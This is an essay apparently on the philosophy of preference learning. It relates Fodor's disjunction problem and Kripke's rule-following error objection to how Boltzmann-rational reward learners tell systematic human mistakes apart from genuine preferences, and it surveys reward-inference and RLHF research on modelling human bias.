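Adding still more features would also make the slips disappear. Suppose the shopper's phone rang on exactly the five good-light trips when she took regular coffee. A learner that records phone calls can infer that she likes regular coffee when her phone rings. If it records enough features, every trip becomes a distinct situation, and the best-fitting reward function ranks whichever tin she bought on that trip above the other, so none of her purchases counts as a mistake. This parallels the earlier point about describing a cause in enough detail.

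Engineers would call the phone-call preference overfitting and apply the standard check, which is to predict trips that the learner has not yet seen. If the phone calls were a coincidence, the prediction will fail. But the same check favours including the light, because she really will take regular coffee on most of her future trips in dim light. Testing on new data keeps a learner from mistaking random slips for tastes, but it doesn't catch systematic mistakes, because they predict future choices as well as tastes do.

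Dretske faced a similar decision about what to leave out. A voltmeter's needle indicates the voltage only if its spring stays the same, and in principle the spring could weaken or break. Dretske treats the spring as part of the fixed background and asks what the needle indicates given that background. He concedes that the choice of what to treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. A designer who leaves out the light also treats it as background, but with less justification, because the light in the shop changes from one trip to the next.

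We could try to remove the dependence on sampling by asking what the shopper *would* buy in each kind of light, however often she goes. Fodor reports that Dretske's theory already counts possible causes as well as actual ones. Imagine a planet with both water and a different liquid, XYZ, that its inhabitants can't tell from water. Someone there who learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ would, on Dretske's view, mean *water or XYZ*, because real water would have prompted the word too. Counting the shopper's possible purchases in the same way means that the preference we infer no longer depends on when she shops. But it also implies that she prefers regular coffee in dim light before she has ever shopped there, so buying it there wouldn't count as a mistake even the first time.

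One way to decide what the shopper prefers is to count only her purchases in good light, when she can see what she is doing. This gives the answer most people want. In the philosophical version, only causes operating under normal conditions fix what a symbol means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to this that go back to Fodor. Even if only dogs cause a symbol in good light, it could still mean *dog in good light* instead of *dog*. And even if the symbol means *dog* when the light is good, something has to explain why it still means *dog* when the light is poor. The second objection is the more serious one for the shopper. Her purchases in good light are evidence of what she prefers in good light. To infer that she prefers the same thing in poor light, we have to assume that her preference doesn't change with the light, but under the rival description it does.

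We also need a reason to treat good light as the normal condition. Fodor considers a coin in his pocket whose diameter varies with both his body temperature and the air temperature. He sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one of these temperatures and that the other is only a background condition. We can say which temperature a thermometer represents because we know what it is for. We treat good light as normal for the shopper because we assume she picks her coffee by looking at it, and that assumption comes from outside the record of purchases.

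### Where the comparison is weaker

The comparison holds well for the systematic mistakes discussed so far, but it is weaker for random ones. The crude causal theory allows no errors, while the Boltzmann rule allows many, as long as the person chooses each inferior option less often than the best one. For example, the 5 regular tins she took in good light still count as errors after the learner accounts for the light.

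This difference closely matches the distinction Mendelovici (2012) draws, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, between occasional and reliable misrepresentation. Taking a fat horse in the distance for a cow is an occasional misrepresentation, while reliable misrepresentation means getting things wrong in the same way all the time. She argues that theories that base content on causes or correlations can allow the occasional kind much more easily than the reliable kind. The more developed theories pick out special conditions that fix content, so that errors can occur elsewhere, but they have trouble with a mistake that also occurs in those conditions. The Boltzmann rule also allows occasional errors but has trouble with reliable ones. It needs no special conditions, because it distinguishes errors from correct choices by frequency alone.

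Mendelovici also separates reliable misrepresentation from illusion, which recurs predictably but leaves most of what a person perceives accurate. A shopper who makes most of her trips in good light resembles someone subject to an illusion, and her dim-light purchases stand out from the others. If she only ever shopped in dim light, she would be closer to a case of reliable misrepresentation. The learner would fit a gap of −1.39, with or without light as a feature, and her purchases would contain no evidence of the error.

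The philosopher Robert Rupert's best test theory is closer to the Boltzmann rule. It holds, roughly, that a symbol means the kind of thing that triggers it most efficiently. If dogs trigger a symbol more efficiently than foxes do, then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs and foxes taken together trigger it less efficiently than dogs alone, so the symbol means *dog* and the occasional fox is an error. This improves on the crude theory because adding a disjunct no longer automatically improves the fit. But foxes on dark nights might trigger the symbol even more efficiently than dogs. Rupert limits his theory to natural kinds, such as species, which excludes "fox on a dark night". That limit resembles leaving the light out of the reward function. In both cases, the error still counts as an error because someone has restricted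 the descriptions that the theory or the learner may use.

Dretske refused to settle for frequencies because he thought any threshold below certainty would be arbitrary. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, someone who draws one without looking does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no better case for setting the threshold at any other number below 100. With two options, the Boltzmann formula does give a principled threshold of one half, but only because it assumes that people choose the better option at least half the time. This assumption is false of the shopper in dim light.

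### Symbols and rankings

The crude causal theory is about the content of a symbol, whereas a preference is a ranking of options. Mendelovici notes that desires and hopes, unlike beliefs, can't be assessed for accuracy. A desire for decaf, for example, can't be false. One might conclude that the two problems are only superficially alike, because a preference has nothing to misrepresent.

But the objects of a preference have content. The shopper might rank *decaf* first, or she might rank *the tin that looks like this* first, where "this" is an appearance that both tins share in dim light. Taking the regular tin is a mistake if she wants decaf, but it satisfies her preference if all she wants is a tin with that look.

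Deciding between these descriptions is a problem about content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* illustrates it with a dog that causes some neural activity. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the activity, so a causal theory has to explain why the activity represents the dog and not the reflected light or the image. The same question arises over whether the shopper's preference is about the coffee or the look of the tin. When a mistake comes from misidentifying an option, then, the difference between symbols and rankings matters little, because Fodor's problem already arises for the objects of the preference.

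It matters more for the smoker who wishes to quit. We know what she means by "cigarette", but not whether she ranks smoking above not smoking. A complete solution to the disjunction problem would determine what her thoughts are about, but not which she prefers. Her case has the same structure as the horse and the cow, because we need some fact that makes some of her behaviour count for more than the rest, but we have no reason to expect the fact that determines what her thoughts are about to also determine what she prefers.

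Another difference is that the crude causal theory is a claim about what *makes* a symbol mean something, whereas the Boltzmann rule is a method of inference. An engineer can reasonably say that the shopper's preference is a fact about her, that her purchases are only evidence of it, and that a learner whose wrong model treats her mistake as a taste has drawn the wrong conclusion. This assumes that there is such a fact, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem her behaviour alone can't determine it, so the engineer has to say what else the fact consists in.

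### Odd preferences and ordinary ones

Most people will find this preference too silly to take seriously, since nobody likes regular coffee only in the dark. Why not forbid the learner to infer preferences that change with the circumstances?

But many preferences really do change. Suppose a man choosing between hot soup and salad takes soup at 95 of 100 winter lunches and 20 of 100 summer lunches. These numbers are the same as the shopper's, so the learner fits the same gaps, +2.94 in winter and −1.39 in summer. This time its conclusion is right, since he likes soup when it is cold and salad when it is hot. If the designer had forbidden his preference to vary with the season, the learner would have fitted a single preference for soup and counted his 80 summer salads as mistakes, and a machine that acted on this would serve him hot soup in summer.

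The two records are identical, but one contains 80 systematic mistakes and the other contains none, so no rule that uses only the counts can classify both correctly. Cold weather changes what a bowl of soup does for the man, while dim light changes what the shopper can see. We know this from our general knowledge of weather and light, and we would have to give the learner that information.

Fodor's problem has the same feature, because some concepts really are disjunctive. "Sibling" applies to brothers and sisters, and someone who applies it to both has not confused one with the other. A theory that banned disjunctive meanings would correctly count the cow case as an error, but it would get the meaning of "sibling" wrong. *Covariance II* presents Fodor's own solution as allowing genuinely disjunctive concepts.

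Whether a preference seems odd also depends on how we describe the circumstances. Many people drink regular coffee in the morning and decaf in the evening. Suppose another shopper, who can read the labels in any light, makes all her dim-light trips before work, when she buys coffee to drink at her desk. Her preference for "regular coffee in dim light" is then just an ordinary preference for regular coffee in the morning, and a designer who ruled it out as absurd would be discarding a real preference.

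A learner that chose the simpler description only because it was simpler would be wrong about what the soup eater wants for lunch, since his record is just as complicated as the first shopper's. This matters because people may object to the first shopper's case more for its complexity than its oddness, as one fixed preference is simpler than two.

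## Kripke's error objection and its counterpart in preference learning

The shopper would buy decaf in any season if somebody fixed the lights. But better lighting wouldn't correct some mistakes, because they come from how a person reasons. Philosophers have discussed these reasoning mistakes mostly through an arithmetic example that Saul Kripke made famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

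### Quus and the woman who forgets to carry

Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks what you have meant by "plus" until now. Suppose that every number you have ever added was smaller than 57. You now add 68 and 57 and answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits your past meaning is 5. Your past additions fit both functions. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants that your memory and your arithmetic are perfect. The puzzle is about what makes it true that you meant addition, not about how you know it.

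A natural answer is that you would have said 125 if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57. A disposition is a fact about what something would do in given circumstances, so a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), simple dispositionalism holds that to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum. Kripke objects that nobody has any disposition to add numbers too long to get through in a lifetime, so your dispositions can't rule out that you meant a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers.

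Kripke's other objection, the error objection, concerns people who are disposed to get sums wrong. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who regularly goes wrong when a sum requires carrying. Asked for 19 + 19, she forgets to carry the 1 and answers 28. We would say that she means addition and has made a mistake. But another function adds each column and discards any carry. It gives 46 for 12 + 34, as addition does, and 28 for 19 + 19. Smith's answers match this function and not addition, so the simple theory implies that she means this function by "+" and that 28 is correct.

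Boghossian (1989) argues in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that theories of this kind assign the wrong meanings and, like the crude causal theory, imply that error is impossible.

### A dispositional theory with room for noise

One could relax the theory so that a person means the function that matches the answer she gives most often. This accounts for occasional slips. If someone answers 38 to 19 + 19 on 96 occasions out of 100 and 28 on the other four, she means addition and has slipped four times. But suppose Smith answers 28 on 90 occasions and 38 on the other ten, when she remembers to carry. The relaxed theory then counts her ten correct answers as the errors.

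The Boltzmann rule becomes a theory of this relaxed kind if we take it as an account of what a preference is, not only a way to estimate one. The probabilities in the formula describe a person's dispositions to choose, and she prefers the option she is most strongly disposed to take, even if she doesn't always take it. If a tutoring program treats each of Smith's answers as a choice and sets β to 1, the utility it fits for 28 will be ln(90/10), or about 2.2, higher than the one for 38.

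Nobody would build a tutoring program that way, but the same fault can affect a learner in more ordinary settings. Suppose a bicycle courier wants to finish every delivery as quickly as possible. She rides to new addresses each day with an accurate map. The map gives the time for each stretch of road between two junctions, but she never looks more than two stretches ahead. She starts many deliveries with a choice like this one, where the last stretch of the river road is mostly a wait at a level crossing.

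| | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Whole journey | The part she looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 2 min | 2 min | 15 min | 19 min | 4 min |
| Hill road | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min | 12 min | 8 min |

She takes the river road on 90 of 100 such deliveries and loses seven minutes each time. Because the addresses are always new, she never learns any slow route well enough to avoid it.

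A Boltzmann learner with β set to 1 again fits a gap of 2.2, this time in favour of the river road. If it is trained only on these choices, with journey length as its only feature, it assigns each extra minute a utility of about +0.31 and infers that she likes long rides. If its features also include level crossings, it may infer that she enjoys waiting at them.

A less far-fetched rival hypothesis is that she cares only about how quick the next two stretches are. This preference leaves the later stretches out of the wish for a quick journey, just as Smith's function leaves the carrying out of addition. Both preferences favour the same road on deliveries of one or two stretches, so we can't use those deliveries to choose between them, just as we can't use small sums to distinguish plus from quus. If the rival hypothesis is right, her 90 trips along the river were correct choices and the ten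 over the hill were slips.

Even a change of course fits both explanations. Suppose a side street leaves the river road after the first stretch and reaches the address in two stretches of five minutes each. From that corner, the level crossing is within the two stretches she looks at, and staying on the river road would take 17 minutes, so she turns off. A courier who really cared only about the next two stretches would turn off there too, even though it looks as if she has just noticed her mistake.

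### Comparing her with other people

Kripke responds, on Wittgenstein's behalf, by appealing to other speakers. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. Kripke offers this as an account of when we can properly say such things, and denies that any further fact underlies them. Boghossian considers a stronger view, on which agreement with the community makes an answer correct.

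The stronger view works for Smith, since nearly everyone else answers 38, but it fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Boghossian argues that if one person takes a cow for a horse on a dark night, 17,000 people with similar eyes will do the same, and the theory implies that they are all right. Pooling the purchases of many shoppers has the same limit. It would reveal a habit peculiar to one shopper, but if everybody in the dim shop picks up the regular tin by mistake, the pooled record contains that mistake many times.

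Agreement is a poor standard for preferences, even in cases like Smith's. If most couriers take the hill road, we may be suspicious of the woman who takes the river road, but their agreement can't make her wrong, because people can differ in taste without anyone being mistaken. Speakers who use "+" in the same shops and schools are trying to mean the same thing by it, but a courier who takes the river road because she likes rivers isn't trying to want what other couriers want.

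### Normal and ideal conditions

Most dispositionalists respond to the error objection by counting only the dispositions a person has in conditions where she doesn't make mistakes. Boghossian sets two requirements for this repair. The conditions must exclude error, or the theory will still assign the wrong meanings. The theorist must also describe those conditions without mentioning what anyone means or thinks.

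We could easily meet the first requirement alone by counting only the conditions in which Smith gives the right answer, but which answer is right depends on what she means. Another option is to ask what Smith would say if she never got tired or distracted and had unlimited time and memory. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out Kripke's reply that this idealised Smith would answer with the sum if she meant addition, but would answer as quus requires if she meant quus. Her ideal answers therefore depend on what she means and can't explain it.

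The philosopher Jared Warren proposed a more careful version in 2020. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, breaks it into three parts: normal conditions, generality and stability. Conditions are normal when nothing inside or outside the person interferes with her general cognitive functioning, as drunkenness or exhaustion would. A disposition is general if it shows itself in the overwhelming majority of situations of a given kind, which is stricter than the bare majority that the Boltzmann rule needs when there are two options. It is stable if checking and rechecking tends to produce the same answer. On Warren's account, a person means addition by "+" if she has a general disposition to answer stably with the sum in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that normality "isn't semantic or intentional or otherwise problematically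 question-begging".

Warren's account handles many mistakes. If someone forgets to carry at the seventeenth step of a long sum, Warren can call it an error because the person has a stable disposition to carry at that step in normal conditions.

Smith is a harder case because she forgets to carry even when she is rested and sober, and she gets 28 again when she checks her work. Her disposition seems to meet all of Warren's conditions, so his theory seems to imply that she means the function without carrying. He could answer that whatever makes her forget is itself a kind of interference. That would be reasonable if she also lost her place in recipes and phone numbers, because a doctor could then diagnose a poor memory without knowing what she means by "+". But if she has trouble only with carrying, the reason for calling it interference is that addition requires her to carry, and the same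 disposition would involve no interference in someone who meant the other function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of this difficulty. Infinitely many functions differ from addition for at least one pair of numbers, and a person who meant one of them would be making a mistake if she answered with the sum for such a pair. Normal conditions would have to guarantee that she means none of these functions. It is hard to see how any description of the conditions could do this without including that she means addition, or at least a function with all the same values.

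A dispositionalist might reply that this asks too much. If meaning addition just is having a certain disposition in normal conditions, then nobody with that disposition could mean some other function, and there is nothing left for the conditions to exclude. That seems fair, but we still need a reason to identify meaning with this disposition rather than another. Guardo points out that the same person is disposed to give some answers when sober and others when drunk, and has both dispositions all along, so dispositionalists must explain why the sober one determines what she means. It isn't enough that this disposition gives the meanings we expected. Neuroscientists can point to brain scans and patients with brain injuries when they identify our stored general knowledge with states of the neocortex, but Guardo argues that dispositionalists have offered no comparable explanation.

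Berg also attacks stability, which Warren defines as the share of other answers falling towards zero as attempts increase. Suppose someone always answers 68 + 57 with 125. What makes it true that she is adding every time, rather than following a rule that requires the quus answer on every prime-numbered attempt? Such attempts become rarer as the count grows, making up 25 of the first 100, 168 of the first 1,000 and about 8 per cent of the first million. The share of her answers that conflict with the strange rule therefore falls towards zero, so her disposition counts as stable for that rule as well as for addition.

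Nobody follows a rule like that, and a reader may think that some other condition will eventually exclude it. Berg's example of elms and beeches is more ordinary. A speaker knows that they are different trees and that the word "elm" applies to only one of them, but she can't tell them apart and calls them all "elms", even in good light and with a clear head. On Warren's account she means *elm or beech*, so she makes no mistake when she calls a beech an "elm". Warren admits that a few errors may occur even in normal conditions. Berg asks what standard would make them errors. The speaker's dispositions in normal conditions can't supply it, because those dispositions produced the errors. Berg concludes that such accounts presuppose semantic norms, in the modest sense of standards for correct use, and so can't explain where those standards come from.

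### Rested, sober, informed and free of bias

A designer could try the same repair on a preference learner by counting only the choices people make when rested, sober and informed. The designer can apply these conditions without knowing what anyone prefers. A watch can record how long the shopper slept, a breath test can detect alcohol, and the shop can print "decaf" on the tin in letters legible in any light.

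If "informed" means that she knows everything that matters to her, we have to know what matters to her before we can tell whether she is informed. The designer can avoid this by fixing a list of facts about each option and making sure she knows them all.

Boghossian argues that no such list could work for a theory of meaning, because almost any background belief can lead to almost any mistake. Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks "magpie". Perhaps he believes that magpies look like that, or that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has told him that this bird is a magpie. To exclude every such belief, the theorist would have to say what each one is about, which is what the theory has to explain. A designer has an easier task, because she can assume what the shopper believes about tins, as long as she doesn't assume which tin the shopper prefers.

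Guardo's question still applies. Suppose a man dances at parties only after two glasses of wine, and then dances until the music stops. If only his sober choices count, he prefers to sit. But his friends may think he always wants to dance and is too shy to do it sober. We can use a breath test to find out when he was sober, but not whether his sober choices reveal what he wants.

The courier meets all three conditions. She has slept well, she hasn't been drinking, and the time for every stretch is printed on the map she carries. If "informed" means that she has the facts in front of her, the conditions don't rule out any of the 90 river trips. We could also require her to be free of bias, but then we would need to know which of her habits are biases.

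A second courier has stiff knees. The first two stretches of any ride hurt him, but after that he is comfortable and doesn't mind how long he takes. Like the first courier, he considers only the first two stretches when he sets out, and he takes the river road as often as she does. Ignoring the rest of the ride is a bias only in her case, because she cares about the whole journey and he doesn't. The learner has yet to infer that she cares about the whole journey.

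The designer could replace "free of bias" with a particular instruction, such as making the courier add up every stretch before she sets off. We can state that instruction without mentioning her preferences, and most of us would probably try it. If she then took the hill road 95 times in 100, we would feel fairly sure that the river road had been a mistake. But we would be assuming that the exercise helped her choose what she already wanted without changing it. The learner needs a similar assumption to apply the preference the shopper shows in good light to choices made in dim light. An exercise that made the man with stiff knees weigh every minute equally would lead him to the wrong road.

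A longer list of instructions would cover more biases, but the designer would need a way to decide which instructions to include. The choosers could decide by endorsing some of them. Otherwise, the obvious principle is to include any instruction that removes an obstacle to choosing what one prefers. That principle refers to the preference, just as a description of normal conditions that excluded every rival to addition would apparently have to refer to addition.

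### How Kripke's case differs from Fodor's

Boghossian points out that a causal theory of meaning is one kind of dispositional theory. If "horse" means whatever causes someone to think "horse", then it means, more or less, whatever she is disposed to apply it to. Fodor's cow and Kripke's forgotten carry are therefore counterexamples to much the same theory, but the mistakes have different sources. Almost anyone would mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, whereas Smith forgets to carry because of her own limited competence at arithmetic, which affects her sums in any setting.

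This affects what a learner could find in the record. The shopper's record includes some trips in good light, but the courier's has no equivalent, because she looks only two stretches ahead on every delivery. Her short deliveries come closest, since the limit makes no difference there, but they fit both accounts of what she wants.

The same person will often make both sorts of mistake. On foggy mornings, the courier may also misread street signs and end up on roads she never meant to take. A designer could improve the data by discarding the foggy trips. But the courier would still have taken the river road on 90 out of 100 clear-weather trips, and there would now be more reason to trust the data from those trips.

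## Choice models that add specific biases

A designer who knows that the courier looks only two stretches ahead can build this habit into the choice model. Discarding the foggy trips does not correct for it. With the habit in the model, the learner compares only the stretches she looks at, which take 4 minutes by the river and 8 over the hill. Her record still gives a fitted gap of 2.2, but the gap now corresponds to a saving of four minutes. The learner therefore infers that each extra minute lowers a route's value to her by about 0.55, whereas the ordinary Boltzmann learner inferred that she liked long rides.

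The new model gives the answer most people want, but only because the designer decided that the two-stretch limit is part of her planner and that she wants the whole ride to be fast. That decision would be wrong for the courier with stiff knees, whose record is the same. Researchers have tried several other ways to replace pure noise with structured error. Each relies on some fact beyond the choices themselves to identify the mistakes.

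### Temptation and false beliefs

In 2015 Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. The model divides the utility of a reward that arrives after a delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures how strongly the person discounts. If k is 1 and d is in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55 to her. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth 3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth 3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

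One simulated walker in their small town sets off for the vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. The following example puts invented numbers on this walk, again with k = 1 and delay measured in steps.

| Where she is | Donut shop (utility 6) | Vegetarian cafe (utility 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 steps away, worth 1.50 | 5 steps away, worth 1.67 |
| At the donut shop's door | 0 steps away, worth 6.00 | 2 steps away, worth 3.33 |

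The walker heads for the cafe because she initially prefers it to the donut shop, but when she reaches the donut shop her preference reverses and she eats a donut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee this change. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

A learner that accounts for discounting can infer a lot from the naive walker's path. If her donut has utility 6, the cafe must be worth more than 9, or she would not have set off for it, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues makes such inferences with Bayes' rule. It starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and computes which combinations best explain the path. A choice counts as a mistake when it gives up *undiscounted* utility or rests on a false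 belief about the town.

A model that includes discounting can treat a frequent choice as an error. Evans and colleagues gave such a model data on three of one person's lunches. She ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, which she reached by the long route. The model put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 59 per cent. A version without discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the cafe trip only as noise. The 59 per cent figure rises if the model's prior makes heavy noise less probable.

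To check whether such inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the same paths to people. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations after seeing earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the cafe. They rated yielding to temptation highest when she ended up with a donut, and avoiding temptation highest when she went the long way round. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker believed. Their three leading explanations were the same as the model's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both cases.

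Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent of them judged that the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so the true split may be even. The result still counts against the view that we infer a person's preference from her most frequent choice, since nearly all of the judges would then have said donuts. However, agreement with human judges shows only that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do. Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard for judging these algorithms.

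### What it costs to assume noise

*Human irrationality*, from 2021, measures how badly a learner does when it assumes Boltzmann choice but the simulated person has a different fault. The artificial worlds have ten states and two actions, and the programmer gives each simulated person one of 64 reward functions. A rational person plans with the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value as the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. The programmer creates a bias by altering one part of the equation. For example, one alteration makes the person overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and another makes her plan only a few steps ahead, like the courier.

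The learner watches the person act and calculates a probability for each of the 64 reward functions. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true one, so lower is better. If all 64 start out equally likely, a learner that ignores what it sees scores ln 64, or about 4.16. Learners that assumed Boltzmann choice could do worse than learners that kept their starting probabilities.

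One of the study's small grid worlds shows how watching someone can be worse than not watching. A short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the range of her planning. The Boltzmann learner assumes she considered both and concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her than the one she took. More evidence of the same kind makes it more confident in that conclusion.

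A learner with the right model of the bias does far better. In many cases the learner needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. Surprisingly, a correctly modelled biased person could reveal more than a rational one. One driving simulation had four possible reward functions and varied how far ahead the driver planned. Drivers with the longest horizon merged in much the same way whatever their reward function was, so the learner scored 1.383 (lower is better), almost the same as the 1.386 (ln 4) it would get by guessing. With the shortest horizon the score fell to 0.690, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake. As with the tea drinker, the driver's mistakes revealed the strength of a preference, but the learner could interpret them only because it knew which mistake the driver was prone to.

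### Fitting the amount of noise

A less ambitious approach keeps the Boltzmann rule and adjusts β to suit the person. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared three learners in simulated grid worlds. The default learner set β to 1. The fitted learner estimated β in a calibration stage, in which the person gave five responses for each of four assigned reward functions. The oracle was given an exact model of the person's errors. Each learner then had to infer an unknown reward function from five new responses.

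When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle, and much better than the default when the people were very noisy. When the people were biased, fitting β helped if they were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not if they were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. With these biased people, the fitted learner often still did much worse than the oracle.

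Ghosal and colleagues also found that it is safer to set β too low than too high. If someone picks an option that is one unit of utility worse than another, the formula gives the true reward function a likelihood of at most exp(−β), which is 0.37 when β is 1 and less than 0.01 when β is 5. A learner that overestimates how carefully the person chooses therefore comes close to ruling out the true reward function after a single mistake.

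Calibration does give a clear meaning to "mistake". Since the experimenters assign the goal, any response that serves it less well than an available alternative is an error, even if the person makes the same error every time. Suppose they tell the shopper to buy decaf, set the utility gap at 1 and watch her in dim light. She buys decaf on 20 of 100 trips, so the best-fitting β is ln(20/80), or −1.39. A learner that used this negative value would interpret her dim-light purchases in reverse and correctly infer that she wants decaf. If the learner restricts β to zero and above, as is usual, the best it can do is set β to zero and ignore those purchases, which is better than taking them at face value but gives it no information about what she wants.

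The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal in the same way as their own. This seems reasonable for the shopper, whose eyesight is the same when she shops for someone else. The smoker is harder to calibrate, because telling her to act like someone who wants to quit doesn't reproduce her craving. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get a person to adopt a calibration goal. Their test with real people had seven participants, who steered through a grid world with slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the participants' demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

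### Habits and learned planners

The Boltzmann rule usually treats a person's choices as independent, so yesterday's mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely today. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead applies the rule to whole policies. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and people are modeled as more likely to adopt policies that bring more reward. Someone who adopts a slightly inferior policy then repeats its errors. In the paper's example, a commuter takes route A four days running although route B is shorter. The usual rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, while the policy model predicts route A.

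They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' moves no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a system trained on many recordings of other players, and it learned a player's habits within a game of less than three minutes.

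Laidlaw and Dragan assume that they know the reward, which is reasonable in a game about delivering soup. Knowing the reward lets them treat a player's roundabout path as an error rather than a preference for walking around the kitchen. They also expect their model to improve reward learning, but they left that for later work.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a commuter has only two routes, with a 73 per cent chance of settling on the one she prefers and a 27 per cent chance of settling on the other. If she chooses afresh each morning, four trips by route A favour the hypothesis that she prefers A by about 55 to 1. If she chooses once and sticks to it, the odds are only 2.7 to 1. In the second case, a modest amount of other evidence could lead the learner to conclude that route A is a bad habit. Without that evidence, a preference for route A remains the better explanation.

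Instead of choosing a form of error in advance, a designer could let the learner infer the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that data alone is not enough, since a learner that may pick any planner can make any reward function fit. The learner also needs something like tasks where the reward is already known, or an assumption that people plan nearly optimally. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, summarise the 2019 work as using demonstrations from many similar tasks and finding that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. According to *Human irrationality*, the benefit over assuming Boltzmann choice was very limited. Shah and colleagues attribute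 this to their neural network being a less reliable planner than exact calculation, so a better network might improve the results, though it would still need the additional information or assumptions.

### How wrong a model can safely be

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred preferences grow with errors in the model. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to that model and whose most likely actions are exactly those demonstrated. The learner still gets this person's reward function badly wrong. They doubt this would happen in practice, because the construction alters the person's behaviour at precisely the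 actions in the data.

In the encouraging theorem, the distance between the person and the model is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence, so halving the divergence halves the bound. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition. But in their experiments with grid worlds and a moon-landing game, which included data from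 real people's play, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

The bound is compatible with the poor results in *Human irrationality*. It allows large errors when the divergence is large, and the biased people in that paper behaved very differently from the Boltzmann model. The bound also gives researchers a reason to keep improving their models, even if none will ever be exact.

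But the theorem assumes that a single true reward function exists and that the right model would find it. It measures the divergence at that reward function, so nobody can calculate the divergence without knowing what the person wants. For the shopper in dim light, the size of the model's error depends on which of her purchases are mistakes. If she wants decaf as much as her good-light purchases suggest, the Boltzmann model predicts 95 decaf tins in 100 trips instead of the 20 she buys, and its divergence from her behaviour is about 1.9. If she prefers regular coffee in dim light by the gap the learner fitted, the same model predicts her behaviour exactly and the divergence is zero.

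Skalse and Abate ask how far a person may depart from an assumed model before the learner draws a wrong conclusion. They show that a learner using the Boltzmann model will identify the best actions, whatever the shape of the noise or the value of β, as long as the person is always most likely to take an action that is best. They find no such tolerance when the learner has the wrong discount rate or is wrong about what the person's actions lead to. A designer therefore need not worry much about random slips, but the shopper in dim light, the courier and the smoker do not meet the condition.

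### Biased labels in the training of language models

Most of these experiments took place between 2015 and 2022 in small artificial worlds. More recent work applies the same ideas to training from human feedback.

In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed giving each comparison its own β. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

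β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with a D of 0.3 kept a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 got only 0.05. The reward model largely ignores comparisons with a low β.

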